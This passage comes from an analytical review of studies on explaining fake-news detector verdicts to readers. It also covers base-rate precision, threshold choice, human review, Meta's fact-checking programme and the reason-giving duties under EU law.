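- the same with scores for the importance of each article and its source
- the same with all of these explanations

Half the stories were fake. The researchers arranged them so that the detector was wrong about every fourth story, with equal numbers of false positives and false negatives.

Without an assistant, 68.4% of the stories that people shared were true, compared with 75.1% when they had all the explanations, a difference of borderline significance (p = 0.050). Adding explanations to the detector's verdict did not improve this significantly. Someone who ignored the explanations and shared only stories that the detector called true would also have shared about 75% true stories, given this mix of stories and errors. On average, therefore, the explanations didn't help people do better than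 the detector alone.

In *The Role of Explainability in Collaborative Human-AI Disinformation Detection*, Schmitt, Villa-Arenas and colleagues (2024) simulated the detector. They showed eight articles to 406 crowdworkers and 27 journalists and chose the truthfulness ratings themselves, deliberately making two wrong. One group saw only the rating. A second also saw a readability grade and highlights marking emotional language and claims worth checking. A third saw a short explanation in ordinary sentences, based on human fact-checks.

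Crowdworkers were 73% accurate before they saw the rating and 82% afterwards, which was better than the simulated detector's 75%. Journalists' accuracy rose from 88% to 89%. With written explanations, crowdworkers were no longer significantly less accurate than journalists. But only ten journalists were in that group, so the test could easily have missed a difference.

The written explanations could draw on sources outside the article, and Schmitt and colleagues describe them as an idealised version of what a future system might write. Their effect is evidence that readers benefit from good reasons, which a CNN that judges wording can't supply. *Beyond Transparency* (Schmitt, Bezzaoui and colleagues, 2025) describes the same three versions and the same number of crowdworkers, so it probably reports the same experiment. It adds that accuracy varied more from person to person with written explanations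 than without them.

In *Designing Effective AI Explanations for Misinformation Detection*, Gong, Liu and colleagues (2025) showed people explanations without verdicts. GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, wrote two kinds of explanation for claims that PolitiFact had rated. Content explanations discussed a claim's wording and structure, and social explanations discussed the speaker's job, party and record of past ratings. In the first of two studies, 213 people judged claims about COVID-19.

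| Explanations shown | Accuracy | Perceived usefulness, 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.7% | – |
| Content | 73.1% | 4.39 |
| Social | 70.6% | 4.55 |
| Both, in agreement | 85.1% | 5.74 |
| Both, in conflict | 60.6% | 4.84 |

Either kind of explanation helped by itself, and the two together helped most when they agreed. When they conflicted, people were not significantly more accurate than those who saw no explanation, but they still rated the conflicting pair as more useful than either explanation alone.

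A second study, with 231 people, added political claims and showed the explanations one after the other. Accuracy was between 69% and 78% when the explanations agreed and between 22% and 35% when they conflicted. People who saw no explanations were right 48% of the time on COVID-19 and 56% on politics, although the study didn't include this group in its statistical tests. One of two conflicting explanations always points to the right answer, so picking one at random would give 50% accuracy. People who saw conflicting explanations did much worse than that, which suggests that the wrong explanation was usually more persuasive.

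The particular claims may have contributed to this. Gong and colleagues sorted claims by whether the explanations GPT-4o had written for them agreed or conflicted, rather than telling it to write each kind, so the two groups of claims may also have differed in difficulty. The paper also reports that, over the full set of claims, GPT-4o correctly judged 44% of those with agreeing explanations and 87% of those with conflicting ones. If that also held for the claims in the experiment, participants who saw agreeing explanations would often have had to reject both of them to reach 85%. Perhaps the two figures were swapped, or the claims selected for the experiment were unusual.

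### Understanding and trust

Mohseni and colleagues tested how well people understood the detector by asking them to predict its verdict on each of the last four stories. People shown all the explanations were right 62.2% of the time, and those shown only heatmaps were right 54.7% of the time. Random guessing would give 50%. No kind of explanation led to significantly better predictions than the verdict alone.

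Participants' written comments suggested more understanding than this. In the heatmap group, 63.5% mentioned the importance of keywords, compared with 17.9% of those who saw only the verdict and its confidence. The heatmap group had learned what kind of evidence the detector used, but not how to predict its verdicts from that evidence. One participant who had felt sure they understood the detector predicted only one verdict in four correctly and wrote, "maybe I didn't understand anything that well".

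Participants in this study had low trust in the detector in every group. It was right 75% of the time, but they estimated its accuracy at 53.1% when shown only the verdict, 58.7% with scores for articles and sources, 50.4% with all the explanations, and 45.6% with heatmaps alone. Only the difference between the article-score and heatmap groups was significant.

Schmitt and colleagues found that both highlights and written explanations significantly increased crowdworkers' trust and their self-rated understanding. Bezzaoui, Stein and colleagues at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology obtained nearly the opposite result with 344 people in *Explainable AI for online disinformation detection* (2025). They used a mock discussion forum about vaccines with six comments, two of which carried a warning of possible disinformation. One group saw only the warning. Another could open an explanation of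 which passages had prompted it and why, and a third also saw a confidence score.

The median rating for understanding was 5 out of 7 in all three groups, and usability ratings hardly differed. Median trust was 5.17 without explanations, 4.58 with explanations alone and 4.67 with both explanations and the confidence score. Trust differed significantly in an overall test (p = 0.02), and in follow-up tests it was significantly lower with explanations alone than without any. The paper's table gives a corrected p-value of 0.14 for this comparison, but that doesn't fit the test statistic beside it and is probably a misprint. The effect on agreement with the warnings was clearer, with the median falling from 6 to 5 in both groups with explanations.

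Bezzaoui and colleagues suggest that details may have overloaded people or made them examine the warnings more critically. The study didn't measure accuracy, so it can't show whether people who disagreed were right.

Readers' preferences are also a poor guide to which explanations help them. Before the main study, the KIT researchers showed designs to eight people, who unanimously preferred longer explanations and wanted to see the passages that had led to a warning. Seven preferred confidence as a percentage. One seemed to think the percentage was a rating of the comment or its author instead of the system's confidence. The main study included all three features, and none of its measures improved. In *Context, Credibility, and Control*, Sangwan and Mäkitalo (2025) had 14 people try a chatbot that argued with them about a claim. About 79% preferred it to an ordinary chatbot, although it sometimes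 invented facts. The researchers collected ratings and comments but did not test whether people judged claims more accurately.

Stated trust can also differ from behaviour. Schmitt and colleagues describe a 2022 study by Epstein and colleagues in which explanations made fake news warnings more effective, although people didn't report trusting the warnings more.

### Accepting wrong verdicts

Agreement with a detector can't measure overreliance by itself. Suppose a detector is right about 75 of 100 articles, and two readers each agree with 75 of its verdicts. The first accepts all 75 right verdicts and rejects the 25 wrong ones, so she judges every article correctly. The second accepts 50 right verdicts and all 25 wrong ones, so she judges half the articles correctly. To tell the two readers apart, an experiment has to include wrong verdicts and report people's responses to them separately.

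In the study by Schmitt and colleagues, the system rated two articles wrongly, calling a true one fake and a fake one true. Both journalists and crowdworkers agreed with the system significantly less on these articles than on the others, so neither group always followed it blindly. Crowdworkers still agreed with the wrong ratings much more than journalists did. Among journalists, those with higher media literacy were less inclined to follow them.

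The researchers gave wrong ratings to one clearly true article and one clearly fake one, to make the errors easier to notice. Overreliance could be higher with ambiguous articles, where readers have less reason to doubt a wrong rating. Because only two articles had wrong ratings, the result also depends heavily on what those articles were about.

Schmitt and colleagues conclude that written explanations in particular led to blind trust. Their main comparison shows that crowdworkers followed wrong ratings. Because it compares kinds of article and groups of people, not versions of the system, it doesn't show whether they did so more often with a written explanation than with the rating alone.

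Other experiments had similar results. In a 2018 study that Schmitt and colleagues summarise, Nguyen and colleagues found that people assessed claims better after seeing correct predictions and often worse after seeing wrong ones. Their assessments improved when they could interact with the system's wrong predictions. Sangwan and Mäkitalo cite a 2022 study in which Lu and colleagues found that credibility labels moved people's beliefs towards the model's prediction whether or not it was accurate. Sangwan and Mäkitalo also describe a 2023 study by Jahanbakhsh and colleagues of a system that predicted how each user would assess posts on Twitter. The system's influence on users seemed to grow over time but was weaker when they had to give reasons for their own assessments.

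These results help to interpret a finding by Mohseni and colleagues. Agreement with the detector was about 0.70 in most groups but 0.51 among people who saw only keyword heatmaps. The researchers consider this lower agreement potentially appropriate, because the heatmaps revealed that the detector relied on keywords, and participants became more cautious. Their interpretation has some merit, since detectors that rely on wording can lose a lot of accuracy on unfamiliar topics and publishers.

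But the detector was right three times in four. If people had looked at every verdict and rejected 49% of them, they would have rejected many right ones, because only 25% were wrong. Even if all their acceptances had been justified, at least 24% of the verdicts would have been right ones that they rejected, and they would have judged at most 76% of the stories correctly. If their rejections had been unrelated to the detector's errors, they would have been right about half the time:

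0.51 × 0.75 + 0.49 × 0.25 = 0.505

The same calculation gives 0.60 for an agreement of 0.70. Readers with a healthy distrust would reject more of the wrong verdicts while still accepting most of the right ones, and a lower agreement rate doesn't show that they do this.

The drop is harder to interpret because of how the study counted agreement. People had to click to see a verdict, and the study counted agreement only when they had done so and then agreed. People with heatmaps checked the assistant less than those with all the explanations, so part of the drop may reflect verdicts they never saw. The comparison of shared stories also left out the heatmap group, so it does not show whether their caution made them more accurate. They estimated the detector's accuracy at 45.6%, which was further from the truth than the estimate from people who saw only the verdict. On this evidence, heatmaps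 reduced reliance in general, and people may have gone from relying on the assistant too much to relying on it too little.

### A month with a chatbot

Each of these experiments took place in a single session. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026) followed people for a month to find out whether help from AI teaches them to judge news by themselves. Participants discussed a headline and its picture with a GPT-4o chatbot that could search the web. Over up to nine exchanges, the chatbot presented evidence and tried to persuade anyone who had judged the item wrongly.

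Of the 105 people who began, 67 completed all three sessions (in weeks 0, 2 and 4) and passed the attention checks. In each session, they judged four items alone, discussed them with the chatbot, judged them again, and then judged new items without help.

Accuracy on the discussed items rose by an average of 21 percentage points. People who started with the wrong answer changed it in 81% of conversations, and those who started with the right answer kept it in 99%. But accuracy on the new items was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in week 0, almost entirely because accuracy on fake items fell.

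This could mean that people came to depend on the chatbot and lost some of their own skill. Their performance at the start of each session gives weaker support for that. It was 6.8 points lower in week 4 than in week 0, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a fall of 15.3 points to a rise of 1.7. The decline was clear only right after people had used the chatbot, when they may have been tired or had stopped checking carefully. The study also had no group that did the same tasks without the chatbot, so four weeks of judging news may have had a similar effect, or the later items may have been harder. Still, the results give good reason to doubt that the conversations taught people much.

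Many participants thought otherwise. The researchers classified 27% as initially sceptical of the chatbot but later more confident in it, and some of this group said it had taught them to check sources.

When the chatbot asked guiding questions, people tended to do slightly worse on fake items during the conversation (a correlation of −0.18) but better on new fake items afterwards (0.29). This is a reason to test chatbots that ask more questions and explain less, but the evidence is tentative. The researchers examined 21 conversational strategies and several outcomes, so some correlations of this size would occur by chance.

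The study provides little evidence about overreliance in the sense of accepting wrong verdicts. Before it began, Rani and colleagues removed the six of 55 items that the system had misclassified, so participants learned to rely on a system that was right about every item they saw. A detector that is wrong about a quarter of the news might have made them more careful or misled them more.

### Why the results differ

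The experiments differ in what people saw and what they could be compared with:

| Study | Source of the explanations | How often the verdicts were right | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni | CNN | Half the time, by selection | Random highlights |
| Mohseni and colleagues | Four detectors, none a CNN | 75% | Bare verdict, or no assistant |
| Schmitt and colleagues | Researchers and fact-checkers | 75% | Bare rating |
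| Bezzaoui and colleagues | Mock-up of a forum | Not varied | Bare warning |
| Gong and colleagues | GPT-4o | No verdict shown | No explanation |
| Rani and colleagues | GPT-4o with web search | Always, after selection | Each person's earlier answers |

Some of the apparent conflict comes from the different comparisons listed in the last column. Comparing an explained verdict with no help measures the combined effect of the verdict and the explanation. Mohseni and colleagues found a gain over no help but none over the verdict alone. The large gains in the last two rows are also gains over no help. Gong and colleagues removed the verdict to isolate the effect of the explanation, but a paragraph arguing that a claim is misleading effectively gives the verdict.

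The results also depend on the task. LIME was the best method when people had to guess the CNN's label, but it did no better than random words when they had to find the true label. Explanations that succeed at the first task make the CNN's label seem reasonable, and a person checking for errors needs to resist that impression. Participants in the KIT study gave opinions about a system rather than judging the news, so its results don't contradict the findings on accuracy.

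Explanations also differ in how much outside information they contain. A heatmap shows only which words affected the score. The written explanations in the study by Schmitt and colleagues and the chatbot's replies included outside evidence, and people became more accurate with them. This improvement may come more from the evidence than from any insight into the detector. Schmitt and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Linder and colleagues in which more detailed explanations were more useful for understanding a fact-checking system but took more time and attention.

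How much people gain from agreeing with a detector depends on how accurate both are. Crowdworkers in that experiment were 73% accurate alone, so adopting every rating from a system that was right 75% of the time would have gained them only 2 points. Journalists were 88% accurate alone and would have lost 13 points. An explanation that encourages agreement can therefore help novices but make experts less accurate. It can also help with articles like those in the training data but cause errors on others. A reader who sees one highlighted article usually can't tell whether agreeing will help.

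People also bring expectations that an explanation may not change. In Mohseni and colleagues' study, participants who expected the assistant to be more accurate at the start tended to rate it as more accurate at the end, though the correlation was weak (0.22). In the KIT study, people who were generally trusting agreed more with the warnings, and older people agreed less. Some of Gong and colleagues' participants said they used conflicting explanations to support what they already believed, while others said the conflict made them look harder at the evidence. The researchers found no strong evidence that conflicting explanations made people especially likely to keep their first answers. People mostly kept them whichever explanations they saw. By contrast, most people who started with a wrong answer and argued with Rani and colleagues' chatbot gave that answer up.

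## Deciding what to do with a detector's score

### When fakes are rare

If fake articles are rare enough, even an accurate detector will be wrong about most of the articles it flags. Suppose a platform runs a detector on a million articles, 1% of them fake, and it classifies 93.5% of each class correctly. That was the overall accuracy of O'Brien and colleagues' CNN on familiar subjects. The detector flags 9,350 of the 10,000 fakes but also 64,350 of the 990,000 real articles, so only 12.7% of its flags are correct. The share rises to about 38% at 98.36%, the accuracy reported for FNDNet, and falls to under 7% at 87.7%, the CNN's accuracy on the topic held out of training.

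If π is the prevalence, meaning the share of all articles that are fake, then

precision = π × recall / (π × recall + (1 − π) × false-positive rate)

*Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) applies this formula to detectors of AI-generated images. At a prevalence of 1%, one detector's precision would be 57%. An ensemble of several detectors would have a precision of 13%, because its false-positive rate was 9.4 times as high.

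The assumption of 1% has some support. According to *Evaluating the fake news problem*, fake news made up 0.15% of Americans' daily media diet, and news of all kinds made up at most 14.2%. Watts (2021) therefore puts fake news at about 1% of news consumption. But prevalence varies widely between platforms. For Science Feedback's *SIMODS Report 2* (2026), which covered six platforms in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain in October 2025, fact-checkers judged 500 posts per platform in each country, drawn at random but weighted by views. The share of misleading posts ranged from 1% on LinkedIn to 25% on TikTok, according to Science Feedback's *What our second measurement says about misinformation on major platforms in Europe*.

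| Share fake or misleading | Where | Correct flags at 93.5% accuracy | Correct flags at 98.36% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | LinkedIn | 13% | 38% |
| 8% | Instagram | 56% | 84% |
| 15% | Facebook | 72% | 91% |
| 25% | TikTok | 83% | 95% |
| 50% | A balanced research dataset | 94% | 98% |

The survey covered only posts on five topics, including health, migration and the war in Ukraine, so the share among all posts on these platforms may be quite different. Many of the posts were videos, which a text detector could judge only from a transcript.

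A detector is therefore more useful on material that already contains many fakes. *Navigating the Web of Misinformation* (2023) tested a detector of misinformation websites on a network of sites. Within one step of the starting points, the detector flagged 915 sites, and about 78% of the flags were correct. Within two steps, it flagged 2,046, but only 47% were correct. The wider search found about 250 more misinformation sites and produced about 880 more false flags.

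The formula also assumes that a detector's error rates stay the same after the test, but they may change. *Decision Models for Definition-Driven GitHub Actions Workflow Smell Detection* (2026) used test results to predict the precision of a detector of badly designed software workflows on another collection. It predicted 77.9%, but the false-positive rate rose from 9.5% to 14.9%, and actual precision was 71.7%. News detectors also lose accuracy on new topics and publishers, so a platform has to measure precision on its own current articles.

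### Moving the threshold

A platform can reduce false accusations by raising the threshold, but the detector will then miss more fakes. The second row of this table repeats the calculation for a million articles. The other rows use invented error rates.

| Threshold | Fakes caught | Fakes missed | Real articles flagged | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 9,900 | 100 | 297,000 | 3% |
| Middle | 9,350 | 650 | 64,350 | 13% |
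| High | 7,000 | 3,000 | 5,940 | 54% |
| Very high | 5,000 | 5,000 | 1,287 | 80% |

The best threshold depends on how harmful each kind of error is. Let p be the probability that an article is fake, A the harm of acting against a real article, and M the harm of missing a fake. Acting does less harm on average when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × A, which means when

p > A / (A + M)

If wrongly removing a real article is nine times as bad as missing a fake, the platform should remove only articles with a probability of being fake above 0.9. If missing a fake is nine times as bad as wasting a fact-checker's time, the platform should send the fact-checker every article above 0.1. A platform can therefore need a different threshold for each use of the same detector.

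This rule works only if p is a calibrated probability for the articles the detector is used on, and a raw score usually isn't. Choosing the threshold that gives the best F1 on a balanced test set doesn't solve the problem either. In *Decision Models for Definition-Driven GitHub Actions Workflow Smell Detection*, thresholds chosen on the main benchmark lowered F1 on the other collection.

### Matching the action to the harm

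Platforms and publishers can use a score in at least five ways. The table ranks these uses by how much harm an error would cause, from least to most. The requirements for each use are judgements based on that harm, not an established standard.

| Use | Harm if a real article is flagged | Accuracy needed | Explanation needed | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering a fact-checker's queue | Some wasted time | Better than the existing order | Highlighted words, to help spot artefacts | Always, since a person makes the decision |
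| Prompting a reader to check | A short delay, and less attention to later prompts | Enough correct prompts to keep readers' attention | A note that a program judged only the wording, and how often it is wrong | Regular samples |
| Labelling the article | Readers distrust an accurate report | Very few false flags, including on small and new outlets | The disputed claim and the evidence against it | Before the label appears |
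| Reducing its reach | The outlet loses readers and may not notice | As for labelling | As for labelling, sent to whoever posted it | Before the reduction, or soon after a temporary one |
| Removing it | Readers can no longer judge the article for themselves | No score based on wording is enough | The rule broken, the evidence and how to appeal | Before removal, and by someone else on appeal |

Even the detector with 12.7% precision would help with the first use. A fact-checker would find one fake in every 100 articles picked at random from the million, but one in every eight picked from the flagged articles. The fact-checker should still read some unflagged articles to find out which fakes the detector misses.

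The same precision is far too low for a public label, because seven out of eight labelled reports would be accurate. Raising the threshold reduces these errors, but even a high score reflects only a report's wording, so someone has to check its claims before a platform removes it as false.

### Sending uncertain cases to people

A detector can abstain on some articles. The developer sets two thresholds, and people review the articles that score between them. *FakeSpotter* (2026) sorts content into six risk bands and reports what share of each band was false in a test of 153 items.

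| Band | Items | Share false |
|---|---|---|
| Very likely true | 35 | 9% |
| Likely true | 28 | 32% |
| Uncertain, leaning true | 11 | 36% |
| Uncertain, leaning false | 18 | 56% |
| Likely false | 13 | 85% |
| Very likely false | 48 | 88% |

If the tool treated the top three bands as true and the bottom three as false, it would be wrong about roughly 32 items, or 21%. If it left items in the "likely true" band and the two uncertain bands for people to check, it would be wrong about 11 of the remaining 96, or 11%. But people would have to check 57 items, more than a third of the total.

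About half of the test items were false, so the shares would be very different where falsehoods are rare. About six of the roughly 74 true items fell in the "very likely false" band. If the tool made errors at the same rate on material that was only 1% false, about 94% of the items in that band would be true. This estimate is rough because it rests on six items, but it means that abstaining only on middle scores may not be enough, and high scores may need review too.

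Disagreement between detectors is another possible reason to abstain. *Beyond Binary Detection* (2026) used two language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 3.0 Flash, to look for misinformation in about 134,000 Reddit posts on cancer. Both models flagged 1,730 posts, and they disagreed on another 3,153. The researchers left the disputed posts out of their analysis. A moderator couldn't do that, and would have almost twice as many disputed posts to read as posts that both models flagged. The models can also make the same mistake, so their agreement doesn't prove that a post is false.

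If human review takes half an hour per flag, checking the 73,700 flags at the middle threshold would take 36,850 hours, about a year of full-time work for 20 people. Checking the 12,940 flags at the high threshold would take less than a fifth of that time and still find three quarters as many fakes. The review time per fake found would fall from nearly four hours to just under one.

Human review also improves on the detector only if reviewers judge articles independently. People often accept a wrong verdict when they are shown one, so a platform could ask reviewers to record their own judgement before showing them the score. It could also include some articles it already knows to be real or fake, to find out how often reviewers simply agree with the detector.

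### What platforms have done

The best-documented example of software and people sharing this work is Meta's fact-checking programme on Facebook and Instagram. Poynter (2025), a journalism institute, describes how it worked. Meta flagged possible misinformation for independent fact-checkers, partly by detecting keywords during major news events. The fact-checkers chose which claims to investigate, consulted primary sources and experts, and rated the claims' accuracy. Meta then reduced the distribution of content they rated false.

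Software helped fill the queue, but people decided what was false. In its description, Meta mentions keyword detection but does not name a type of model, and there is no basis for assuming it used a CNN.

In January 2025, Meta announced that it would end the programme, starting in the United States, saying that the fact-checkers had biases of their own. The Associated Press's *Meta says it will follow X, replace fact-checking with Community Notes* reports that notes written by users would replace the programme, much as on X. Under the plan, professional fact-checkers would no longer review US posts after Meta detected them and before it reduced their reach.

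Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, also complained about errors in automated moderation. According to PolitiFact's *Meta ending third-party fact-checking partnership*, he said that wrongly censoring 1% of posts would affect millions of people. The example of a million articles supports his concern, since a false-positive rate of 1% would flag 9,900 real articles, almost as many as there are fakes. But PolitiFact points out that the fact-checking programme didn't remove posts. Its human step also protected against this kind of error. Automated moderation did not end with the programme, since Zuckerberg's plan included new settings for Meta's own content filters.

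Outsiders have trouble checking how platforms treat misinformation. In January 2026, Science Feedback and its partners used an EU procedure to ask platforms for data on which accounts earn money from their posts. The platforms had not replied when the results came out.

### The duty to give reasons in the European Union

The strongest legal duties come from the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which has applied in full since February 2024. The text published by the Council of the EU (2022) requires services that host users' content to send a "clear and specific" statement of reasons when they restrict it because it is illegal or breaks their rules. The restrictions listed include removal and demotion, but not a warning label that doesn't affect an article's visibility.

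The statement must include:

- the facts and circumstances behind the decision
- whether the service used automated means to detect the content or to decide
- the law or rule in question, and why the content breaks it
- how the user can challenge the decision

The service must give this statement to the user who posted the content. If a reader shares a newspaper's article and a platform demotes the post, the reader gets the reasons, but the newspaper might not. Online platforms must also send their statements to a public database, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

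Users have at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge. Qualified staff must supervise the decision on the complaint, and the platform can't fully automate it. The DSA doesn't require the same for the original decision, so a platform may let a detector demote an article and involve a person only if the user complains. Small platforms are exempt from the complaint rules. A user can also take the case to an independent dispute body. The body normally has 90 days to decide, or 180 in very complex cases, and its decision doesn't bind the platform.

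Once a year, all but the smallest services must publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation, but they don't have to name the type of model. An overall accuracy figure wouldn't help much, because it doesn't show what share of the flags are wrong.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions about them. The EU's Court of Justice explained this right in a February 2025 ruling, described in CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025). A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that the customer must be able to understand which personal data the company had used and how. It may help to say how different data would have changed the result, but handing over an algorithm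 is not enough. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, a court or data protection authority must see the information and decide how much to disclose.

datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring* adds that a detailed description of every step isn't sufficient either. That would rule out sending an author the phrases and amounts for all 300 filters in a network like Kim's.

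However, the GDPR will seldom apply to a fake news verdict. It protects individuals, not companies, so a publishing company whose article gets a label would have no case. This right also covers only decisions that are based on personal data and have legal or similarly serious effects. A freelance journalist might have a case if she loses income because a program has restricted her account.

The AI Act, the EU's law on AI systems, currently adds very little. The European Commission's *Article 86* sets out a right to an explanation of decisions based on high-risk systems. The article has applied since 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed until 2 December 2027 the rules that classify systems as high-risk, such as those meant to influence elections. According to AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, the right matters only where the GDPR doesn't already provide one.

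Most news detectors probably won't count as high-risk even then. The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* gives examples of systems intended to influence elections, such as targeted political advertising and applications that recommend a party to voters, but none is a fake news detector. In *Intentionality Unlocked* (2026), the European Partnership for Democracy says the draft guidelines exclude general recommender systems, even if they affect political opinions, and asks the Commission to include moderation systems tuned to promote or suppress electoral content. A detector built to demote false election stories could fall into that group. As of September 2026, the Commission planned to adopt the final guidelines by the end of the year.

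### Whether a heatmap is enough

A heatmap of influential words would not satisfy the DSA by itself. It would show the text's author which words raised the score, but not which rule the text had broken, what was false about it or how to appeal. In a complaint against YouTube, the civil rights organisation GFF argues that a statement of reasons must fit the particular case and identify the disputed aspect of the content. A heatmap could at most help locate a passage. It would come closest to an adequate reason if the platform's rule concerned wording, such as a ban on sensational headlines.

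The GDPR ruling better fits a different kind of explanation, which tells the author what change would have led to another result. For "shocking truth officials said", the explanation would be that deleting "shocking" changes the label to real, which is easy to understand and test.

A persuasive justification that a language model wrote afterwards wouldn't satisfy the DSA either, because the platform must give the facts and circumstances it relied on. If a moderator had first checked the claim and found it false, the platform could truthfully give that finding as its reason.

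### The costs of caution

Careful review takes time, and false stories spread in the meantime, often faster than true ones. *The reach of commercially motivated junk news on Facebook* cites Vosoughi and colleagues as evidence for this, but their study covered only stories that fact-checkers chose to examine, so other false stories may spread differently. The paper also cites Le Monde's analysis of 101 false claims, which had 4.3 million Facebook shares. If half of a story's readers see it within 12 hours, a check that takes a day comes too late for most of them.

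One compromise is to slow an article's spread for a few hours while somebody checks it. Whether this is fair depends on the threshold. In the example, the platform would slow about seven real articles for every fake one at the middle threshold, and fewer than one at the high threshold. Even a short delay can ruin a breaking news report. The delay also counts as a demotion, so the DSA's duty to give reasons applies from the start.

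Delay hurts wrongly accused authors too. A dispute body that decides in an author's favour after 90 days may restore an article that nobody wants to read any more. A quick appeals process with enough staff would help these authors more than a detailed explanation of the score.

Giving reasons can also help dishonest writers evade detection, especially if a writer with many accounts collects enough reasons to work out what the detector flags. The DSA does not require reasons for deceptive, high-volume commercial content, which limits what spammers can learn this way.

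The risk is greatest when an explanation points to wording. If a platform instead tells a writer which claim is false and cites the evidence, the writer learns little about the detector and would have to change the claim to answer the objection. But somebody has to check the claim first, which takes longer than producing a score. The platform could give its full technical explanation to a court or regulator in confidence, as the GDPR ruling allows for trade secrets.
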